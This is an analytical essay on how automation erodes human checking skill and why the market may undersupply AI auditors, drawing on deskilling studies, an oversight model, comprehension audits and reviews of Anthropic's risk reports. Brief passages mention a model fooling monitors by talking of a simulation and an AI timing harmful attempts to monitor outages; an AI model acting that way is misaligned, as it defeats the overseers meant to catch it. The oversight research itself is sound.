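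Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether an occupation's work could be done remotely. Employers may be reluctant to take on beginners they can't train in person, or may be hiring abroad, and either could look like an effect of AI in occupations that involve a lot of computer work. But the November 2025 version of the ADP study reports similar results when it excludes occupations that people can do from home, so remote work probably can't explain the whole gap.

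The payroll and unemployment results don't necessarily conflict. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a sales assistant is missing from payrolls in the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. This still reduces the supply of overseers, because the graduate isn't learning to program at work.

Results from other countries vary. Ide cites a British study with effects similar to the American ones, while in Brazil AI seems to displace young people in administrative jobs and help those in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that many people used chatbots and reorganised their work around them, but their earnings hardly changed. In an American study, Johnston and Makridis found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the study's data weren't detailed enough.

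None of these studies measures breadth, meaning whether the same person goes on to work in a second and third field. They count how many young people have jobs in an occupation, or how many have no job. Junior hiring could rise while fewer people move between fields. A fall in hiring might even make careers more varied, if people who can't get into programming start in biology and move to software later.

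Career histories could answer part of the question. Researchers could use records like the LinkedIn profiles that Yan and Zhou used to compare how many fields people had worked in by age 30 before and after ChatGPT's release, but people who were 22 when it came out won't turn 30 until about 2030. Job titles also wouldn't show how much anyone had learned, so the comparison would need a test of unaided skill in each field.

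## How checking skill fades when automated checks work well

People who already know several fields can lose their skills when machines do most of the checking. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machinery and take over when it goes wrong. Watching gives operators no practice at running the plant, so a once-experienced operator may be out of practice by the time they have to step in. They then need more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong.

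Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people find it harder to recall things they rarely use. Bainbridge thought operators could build up this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. The people watching the first automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, and later operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills. Operators of the most successful automated plants might therefore need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene.

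After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on something that hardly changes. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

In Bainbridge's account, operators lose their skills as a side effect of automation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show that an organisation may also choose to let skills fade, even if it foresees the loss and bears all the harm from missed errors.

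In their model, staff and an automated checker look for one kind of error, such as a flaw in a change to a program. The checker occasionally stops working for a while. Staff lose some of their skill each period, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. Gan and Gan measure skill and the checker's contribution on the same scale, so the two add up. With the numbers from their example,

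evidence = 0.25 + staff skill + checker's contribution

share of errors detected = Φ(√evidence − 1.645)

The 0.25 represents what people without special training can see. Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50%. Subtracting 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5% of harmless cases.

The best checker in the example contributes 16 and the weakest 2.25. If staff have a skill of 0.48, the formula implies that one more unit of skill raises detection by about 10 percentage points with the weakest checker, but by only 0.2 points with the best one, because detection is already 99.3%. The same unit would add almost 16 points if there were no checker. But the checker works most of the time, so an organisation with the best one has little reason to pay for extra skill.

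The table shows what each organisation ends up with after its checker has worked for a long time and then fails. The figures come from a simulation with invented parameters.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
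| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would detect 12.6% of errors, and staff who worked with the best automated checker do not do much better when it fails.

The organisation with the best checker is still better off on average. Over a long history of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. But during failures it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. If it bears 30% of the harm and has the intermediate checker, its staff detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. An AI company may be closer to this position, since much of the harm from a missed failure would fall on other people.

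The result requires skill and the checker to be substitutes while the checker works, so that each adds less when there is more of the other. In Gan and Gan's formula, this is always true if the organisation accepts false alarms in more than about 2.3% of harmless cases. With a stricter limit, extra skill can become more useful as the checker improves, but only where people and checker together detect fewer than half of the errors. This exception doesn't apply to a checker that can detect at least half of the errors without skilled staff.

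Some tools might not fit the formula. For instance, a tool that displays a model's internal activity might be useless to a beginner but very useful to an expert, so improving it would give an organisation a reason to keep more experts.

### Why retraining comes too late

In the table, training starts to help one period after the checker fails, so the staff recover fairly quickly. Real training may take longer. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff need a skill of 1 to meet the organisation's target, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above throughout, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, so before the checker fails, the organisation needs staff with over a third more skill than the target requires.

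An organisation needs less of this reserve if it hires experts, trains people in advance or accepts more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker lets false alarms rise from 5% to 20% during a failure, its staff initially detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. A second checker might also take over, or the organisation could stop the work until the first one is running again. An AI company that can safely pause an agent whenever its monitor goes down may need very little human reserve to cover those failures.

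All of these responses depend on somebody noticing that the checker has failed. The monitors fooled by Claude Mythos 5's talk of a simulation would still have produced verdicts, so nobody would have known to pause the agent.

Gan and Gan also assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down. An AI system trying to cause harm might wait for an outage. With the best checker, staff would then miss 78.5% of its attempts at first, compared with the 8.8% average. An organisation could protect itself by always keeping enough skill to detect half of all errors without the checker, which raises its costs by about 15% in the example. Even this would not cover kinds of harm that staff had never practised detecting.

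### Doctors and pilots who rely on automation

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths. The date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations.

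The margin of error runs from a 1.6-point fall to a 10.5-point fall. The patients also differed, with more men and a slightly lower median age in the later group. The decline persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. They may have found less because they lost patience and hurried on days without AI, rather than because they lost skill.

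Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, that number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the drop only narrowly missed significance. The detection rate for advanced adenomas is more reassuring. It did not change, so doctors may have missed only less serious growths.

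A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, while inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

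Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Another possible explanation is that AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, where a loss might show up first. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%.

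A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues makes the Polish result look less general. Throughout the study, doctors used AI in some examinations and not in others, much like the Polish doctors, but their unaided detection didn't decline. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) suggests that some of them learned from the AI, but urges caution. Ordinary experience over the three years could have offset a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It's plausible that regular use of AI makes experienced doctors worse when they work without it, but the evidence is weak.

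Studies of pilots cover people who have relied on automation for much longer. According to Margondai and colleagues, Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that pilots largely kept their ability to handle the controls but were worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Overseeing an AI system is almost entirely mental work of this kind, so these results are more worrying for overseers than a loss of manual skill would be.

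Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. How much the pilots had flown recently predicted their performance better than their total flying experience did. The study was observational, so better pilots may have sought out more practice. Still, it suggests that an AI company shouldn't assume that someone who spent ten years investigating networks earlier in their career can still do it.

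### What people retain after working with AI

Experiments can control who uses AI, but they are usually short. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 mostly junior programmers on two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar programming library. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everybody then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer needs most. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

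Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. The four who had it do everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more capable programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The experiment also measured learning over less than an hour, so it doesn't show that somebody who already knew Trio would forget it.

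Other experiments from 2026 had similar results, with some exceptions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 12 maths problems later solved fewer problems without it than a control group did, and gave up on more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed, although they may have been weaker to begin with.

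*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people with AI help finished a board game holding about 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for people without it. In later rounds without AI, the two groups' performance didn't reliably differ, but the people who had been helped rated their own success higher. An overseer with the same overconfidence might not ask for training, and their employer couldn't find out that they needed it by asking them how they were doing.

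Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But people using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, while a language model can take over that reasoning too. It is still unclear whether this makes generative AI worse for skills.

### Keeping up several fields at once

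None of these studies looked at generalists, people who cover several fields. But if skill depends on recent practice, generalists should find it harder to maintain their skills, because they have less time to practice in each field.

Gan and Gan treat each skill as a separate detection task, with its own target and rate of loss, so their formula can illustrate how dividing practice among fields affects a generalist. In the organisation with the weakest checker, regular practice keeps staff at a skill of 5.12, enough to detect 75% of errors on their own. If a generalist divides the same amount of practice equally among three fields, and practice in one does not improve skill in the others, their skill in each settles at a third of that level and they detect 40% of errors in each.

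Three specialists who each detect 75% of signs would catch 42% of the failures that need all three signs, if their hand-offs never failed. The generalist would catch 6.5%. The generalist does better only if fewer than 39% of hand-offs succeed. That limit was 69% in the earlier example, where the detection rates were 90% and 70%. The gap would be smaller if the fields were related, since practice in one would help with another. A coordinator who only has to understand the specialists' reports would presumably need less practice too.

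AI tools are also better in some fields than in others. Suppose an overseer uses the weakest checker in each of three fields and catches about 65% of the failures that can be detected only from all three signs. Replacing one checker with the best one raises this to 75%. If that checker then fails, the overseer catches only 16%, compared with 57% if one of the three checkers had failed before the replacement. The overseer's weakest skill is now in the field with the best tool, where they may also have had the least reason to learn in the first place.

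### Practice minimums and tests without the tool

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Some regulators now require practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and regularly practise handling abnormal events. Airline pilots need at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

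Similar rules would take up a lot of time for overseers who cover several fields. Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter come to 56 hours, or about 11% of working time at 40 hours a week. If an overseer needed that much unaided practice in each of three fields, they would spend almost a third of their time on it. Employers may not be willing to pay for that when the AI tools are working well.

Counting hours of practice doesn't show whether people can still find errors, and the hours themselves can be hard to count. In 2013, America's aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government inspector found that the regulator couldn't determine how often pilots were doing so.

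Gan and Gan would set the amount of practice by how well people detect errors without the tool. An organisation could plant known errors in already verified work, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test in AI-written research. Staff would check this work with the AI tool, then check comparable work without it. The organisation should also count how often they object to sound work, since someone who rejects everything will find every error. Testing the tool separately on the same cases can reveal a silent failure or show that people are deferring to it too much.

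Such tests need many cases. With 100 flawed and 100 sound ones, the margin of error is larger than the skill that staff in the model would lose in one period, so an organisation might have to combine results from several people or wait longer between tests. Planted errors test only whether people can find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Bainbridge also warned against making an automatic system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation might avoid that problem by planting errors in the work to be checked and telling staff that it does so.

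Changing how people use AI may prevent some of the loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people received feedback meant to help them decide when to rely on an AI assistant. When they later worked without the assistant, they did about as well as people who had never used AI.

### Comprehension audits

AI now writes most of the new code at leading AI companies, so their staff may stop understanding the systems they are responsible for. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question staff to test their understanding. An auditor would choose and study a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they would have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and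 how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. Individuals wouldn't be punished, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

A company could audit a random sample of its work instead of all of it. If people didn't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they didn't understand. If they didn't understand 5% of it, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Auditors could also look for warning signs, such as a fall in the number of comments people make when reviewing code.

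Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers in open-source AI projects were making fewer comments per line of code. By the second quarter of 2026, changes with detectable AI use received 36% as many comments per line as all changes had in early 2024. But regular contributors who used AI were submitting about three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing roughly as many comments as before, spread over far more code. For code without detectable AI use, the comment rate also fell, to 46% of its earlier level, so AI-written code can't be the whole explanation unless much of it went undetected.

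Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, so the grading rules are untested. The audits would also test something slightly different from checking skill. A researcher could explain their own project well and still miss an error planted in somebody else's, so a company would need both kinds of test. No single person would have to know every field, because a team can pass if at least one member can answer each important question. But the auditors would also ask how the parts work together, and specialists who had each studied only their own part would probably struggle to answer.

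## Why higher pay may not produce more AI auditors

Comprehension audits, like other outside checks, would need people who can follow several kinds of work. In Lazear's model, a shortage of such people corrects itself because λ rises, and their pay rises with it. For this to happen with AI auditors, there must be a buyer who wants a thorough audit, can recognise one and will pay extra for it. People must also be able to respond to the higher pay within a reasonable time.

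### What a pay rise could achieve

In the earlier example with independent, uniformly distributed skills, a job that needs five skills attracts 1% of people when λ is about 1.46. If the economy comes to need 2%, λ has to rise to about 1.60, which raises pay by just under 10% for someone whose weakest skill stays the same. If λ can't rise, the share stays at 1% and half the posts remain empty.

In this example, a pay rise would also attract competent people. Suppose a competent auditor needs a level above 0.5 in all five skills, which about 3.1% of people have. At λ = 1.46, only about a quarter of these people do the job, because the others earn more as specialists. When λ rises to 1.60, nearly three quarters of the newcomers are competent. In the earlier example with ten skills, higher pay brought in nobody competent because every competent person had already chosen the job at the starting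 λ of 2.

| Specialist pay | λ | Share doing the job | Share doing it with all five skills above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.46 | 1.0% | 0.86% |
| Unchanged | 1.60 | 2.0% | 1.59% |
| 10% higher | 1.60 | 0.97% | 0.83% |

The last row shows why auditors' pay has to rise relative to other pay. If specialist jobs also pay 10% more, slightly fewer people work as auditors than before, despite the rise in λ.

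### The market for AI assurance

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It includes audits, impact assessments and software tools. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British sector at more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 jobs, and values its 2024 output at about £1.01 billion. It also gives a November 2024 estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the size of the market evidently depends on what you count. Independent outside firms are a relatively small part of the market.

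The government thinks the sector's output could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to wider use of AI. Output per worker is about £81,000, and at that rate the sector would need more than 230,000 people. That number could be too high, because AI tools may let each person do more and governments tend to publish optimistic forecasts for industries they want to promote. But even a fraction of that growth would require hiring many more people.

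The UK government says assurance providers struggle to find employees with the full range of skills, which probably include machine learning, law, and AI governance and standards. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Lazear's prediction, because the complaint is about the combination of skills. However, employers who say they can't find people sometimes mean they can't find them at the pay on offer. The government also admits that nobody is sure which combination the work requires.

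For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 professionals and experts in the field about the skills that assurance professionals need. They agreed on technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. In the uniform example, a job with three independent requirements needs a λ of only 1.11 to attract 1% of people and 1.16 to attract 2%. A shortage of people with those three skills should therefore be fairly cheap to fix. Fixing it costs more if auditors of advanced models also have to know security and biology.

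Figures on pay and vacancies would show whether the market is correcting the shortage of AI auditors. If vacancies stayed open while auditors' pay rose faster than specialists' pay, people would be responding slowly to the higher pay. If relative pay stayed the same too, something would be preventing the shortage from raising it. Nobody appears to have published such figures, so the argument that pay isn't correcting the shortage rests on reasoning about how the market works.

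A voluntary agreement in the United States has created sudden demand for AI auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the terms the White House announced on 3 December 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

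The companies can sign a contract in four weeks but can't train anybody in that time, so they have to choose from people who already do this work. They have also promised only to hire an auditor, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a weak one.

The six companies may need few auditors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment at Anthropic by METR, the outside evaluator, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If all six companies had a team of that size throughout the year, they would need 15 people, and with six auditors each they would need 36. British assurance alone has 12,500 people, but it's unclear how many of them could investigate an advanced model. If hardly any could, the six companies would be competing for the staff of a few organisations.

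### Who pays and who bears the harm

Groves and colleagues distinguish second-party assurance, where the provider has a contract with the company it examines, from third-party assurance, where it has no such contract, as when a government appoints the auditor. By this definition, the auditors that the six companies hire will be second-party, even if people call them independent. The company that might have to delay a product because of an audit will also choose the auditor and, in most cases, pay for the audit.

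A company that wants to find its own mistakes will pay more for an auditor with broad skills, but one that only wants a clean report won't, and may even prefer an auditor who is less likely to notice a problem. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that what the client wants affects the audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the auditors who measure factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

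METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Taking no payment makes METR more independent, but it also means that Anthropic's demand for its work doesn't raise what METR can pay its staff. A nonprofit in this position can hire more people only if donors or someone else will fund them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the job.

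Much of the harm from a missed failure falls on people outside the contract. Suppose a failure would do 100 units of harm, 20 of them to the developer, and an auditor with broad skills is 10 percentage points more likely to catch it than one with narrow skills. The broad auditor is worth an extra 10 units to society but only an extra 2 to the developer. If the broad auditor charges 5 more, the developer hires the narrow one. λ can't rise to the work's full value to society because the people who would gain most from the work aren't paying for it.

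Liability laws and public anger after an incident can increase the developer's share of the harm. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Companies that accept such delays presumably see some benefit in catching failures, but that benefit is probably worth less to them than to the people a serious failure could harm.

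### When nobody can tell a good audit from a bad one

Buyers will pay more for skill only if they can recognise it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. The same could happen to audits. Suppose a thorough audit costs 150 to carry out and is worth 200 to the buyer, while a superficial one costs 40 and is worth 50. If half of all auditors are thorough and buyers can't tell them apart from the rest, buyers will pay at most 125, the average value of an audit. That is less than a thorough audit costs, so the thorough auditors leave, and buyers then pay no more than 50.

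The UK government describes the quality of British assurance services as unclear. Certificates for AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by Britain's national accreditation service issues one. Its roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Like Akerlof's car buyers, a hospital or bank that wants someone to check an AI system it has bought may therefore be unable to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

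Large developers know more about their models than any auditor does and could probably tell whether an audit was any good, but they don't necessarily want a thorough one. The governments and members of the public who do want one often can't judge its quality. Cotra argues that if an evaluator goes into a company and comes out with only a general verdict on risk, outsiders have no way to know whether the investigation was competent.

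Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their reasoning. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. It could also make pay reward careful auditing, because careful auditors would build a reputation they could charge for. But the company being evaluated may object. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to prevent other developers from seeing confidential information.

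### Who would train for the job

Lazear's later work on training helps explain why few employers will pay someone to learn an unusual mix of skills. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2009), Lazear assumed that every skill is useful at many companies, but that each company gives the skills different weights. With two skills, a person's output is

output = w × x1 + (1 − w) × x2

where w is the weight that a particular employer gives to the first skill. Lazear's example is a small software company that helps people reduce their taxes. Its managers need to know some tax law, some economics and some programming. Plenty of employers want each of these, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions.

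The formula adds skills together, so it doesn't include the weakest-skill rule, but it can show who gains from training. In an invented example, an audit organisation gives machine learning and biology a weight of 0.5 each, while AI developers give machine learning 0.9 and biology 0.1. A machine learning researcher could take a course that costs 3 and adds 10 units of biology. The extra biology is worth 5 to the audit organisation and 1 to a developer.

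If only one audit organisation wants this mix, it can keep the researcher by paying slightly more than a developer would. The researcher then gains only about 1 from the course and won't pay 3 for it. The organisation gains about 4 if the researcher stays and nothing if they leave, so it will pay for the course only if it thinks they are more than 75% likely to stay. If several audit organisations wanted the same mix, they would bid the researcher's pay up towards 5, and the researcher would be willing to pay for the course.

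An unusual mix of skills gives people a reason to stay, since they would earn less elsewhere. But audit work also teaches skills that developers value highly. Someone who spends eleven weeks inside an AI company, studying its data and interviewing its staff, learns a lot about how advanced models are built. Audit organisations may therefore be training people whom developers will later hire.

People who train at their own expense need to believe that demand will last. Suppose that learning a second field costs someone 60 in lost earnings and would then bring in an extra 10 a year for 12 years if demand lasted. Ignoring interest, the training is worthwhile only if they think demand has more than a 50% chance of lasting. They have good reason to doubt that it will, because the American companies' promises are voluntary and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Groves and colleagues'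 interviewees expected regulation to be one of the main things that would make assurance a profession, but the study describes a worldwide shift towards deregulation.

A slow response can also turn a shortage into a surplus. If pay jumps and it takes three years to learn another field, everyone who responds will arrive at about the same time, after companies have already found another way to get their audits done. People who foresee this will be more cautious about training.

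AI developers want the same people. They have promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the same deadline, so each company may be recruiting from the pool that its auditor depends on. As in the last row of the table, raising auditors' pay does little to attract more auditors if developers raise pay for their internal teams by the same proportion.

Independence rules make it harder for auditors to compete for staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The rule is sensible, but some of the people who best understand a developer's models have worked there and often own shares in it. Gyges would apply something closer to the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to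 employees of AI companies. In a field this small, a strict rule would exclude many people with the right skills, and higher pay wouldn't make them eligible.

### Whether breadth is what auditors lack

An auditor with broad skills can still miss a problem that the company hasn't disclosed. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low in a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR then reviewed the internal version, which contained material Anthropic had left out of the public one.

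Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

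The reviewers had the same skills before and after they read those examples, so access alone changed their view of the monitoring. On the main question, they still agreed that the risk was low. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's passage on this speed-up. The public version described it as significant but less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In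 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

Here too, even a reader who knew every relevant field could not have reached METR's conclusion from the public version. The UK government lists access to information as a separate barrier for assurance providers. Companies may withhold information to protect trade secrets or because they have other priorities, and some don't realise how risky their systems are.

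Auditors with access still need skill. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Even the published estimate took a lot of judgement. METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. An auditor who knew statistics but not how developers tune models to benchmarks might have reported only the 1.9 figure.

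The same Risk Report contains an example where the first step needed hardly any expertise. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months ending in April 2026. Anyone with access to the records could have checked whether the filters were running. Judging how much danger this created is harder, because it requires knowledge of biology, of what the model could do, and of what the contractors were asking it.

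Broader skill helps an auditor more when they have more access to evidence. Suppose an auditor can see the evidence for 40% of a company's serious failures and recognises half of those failures. They catch 20% of the total. A broader auditor with the same access who recognises 70% would catch 28%. Giving the first auditor full access would help more, since they would then catch 50%. With full access, the broader auditor would catch 70%, so the extra skill would add 20 percentage points instead of 8.

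Some auditors are now closer to full access. METR's team at Anthropic has what the company calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If other developers grant similar access, a lack of breadth could soon limit auditors more than it does now.

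Auditors may also lack authority. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. An auditor who can't stop a release can still put pressure on the company by publishing a damaging report, but even a highly skilled auditor can do this only as long as the company allows publication.

### Certification, public money and mixed teams

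The British government's main response is to turn AI assurance into a profession. It plans a consortium that will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assurance providers need. A certificate or a register of professionals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also considered certifying firms' methods and accrediting the firms themselves, but decided that the market wasn't mature enough for either.

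A certificate would help most with recognising quality. In the example of thorough and superficial audits, a buyer who could identify the thorough auditors would pay them up to 200, and those auditors would stay in business. A common syllabus should also encourage training. If ten employers want the same certified mix of skills, the mix is no longer unusual, and people have more reason to pay for their own courses.

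But a certificate's value depends on the methods it tests, and examiners can't easily test candidates on methods that don't exist yet. Cotra argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. The British government similarly objects that certifying audit methods could suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certification can also be slow. In a 2021 survey about a scheme for security products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

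The people Groves and colleagues interviewed supported certification but didn't think it would solve every problem. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, because auditing AI in finance requires different knowledge from auditing it in social media. Separate tracks would also make it easier to put together a team. If 30% of candidates can pass in each of three unrelated fields, only 2.7% can pass in all three, but an employer can easily find one person for each field. A certificate in each field wouldn't show who can combine the findings, so the scheme would need to test that too.

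Certification doesn't affect who chooses the auditor or who suffers from a missed failure. A developer that wants a lenient audit can still look for the most lenient certified auditor.

Public money could help with both, depending on what it pays for. Britain's AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11 million for new tools and methods for checking AI systems, rather than for training people. At the sector's current output per worker, that equals what about 136 people produce in a year. The government won't decide whether to invest more in training until the skills framework is ready. Since training takes years, waiting for the framework will delay any increase in supply, although paying for courses before anyone knows which skills matter would be wasteful.

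Governments could also pay for the audits. A public buyer has more reason than a developer to care about harm to the public, so it should be willing to pay more for a broad auditor. The money could still come from the industry, as it does in American banking, where national banks pay compulsory fees to their federal supervisor but can't dismiss its examiners. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR has no such protection from dismissal. If a regulator assigned the auditors and funded them through a fee on AI developers, the arrangement would be closer to the bank model, and to the experiment in Gujarat. The regulator would still have to match developers' salaries, which governments often find difficult.

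Mixed teams reduce the need for people with broad skills rather than increasing their supply, and they work as long as members can share what they find. Anthropic already uses several evaluators. It names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says it is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Together they probably cover more fields than any one person could.

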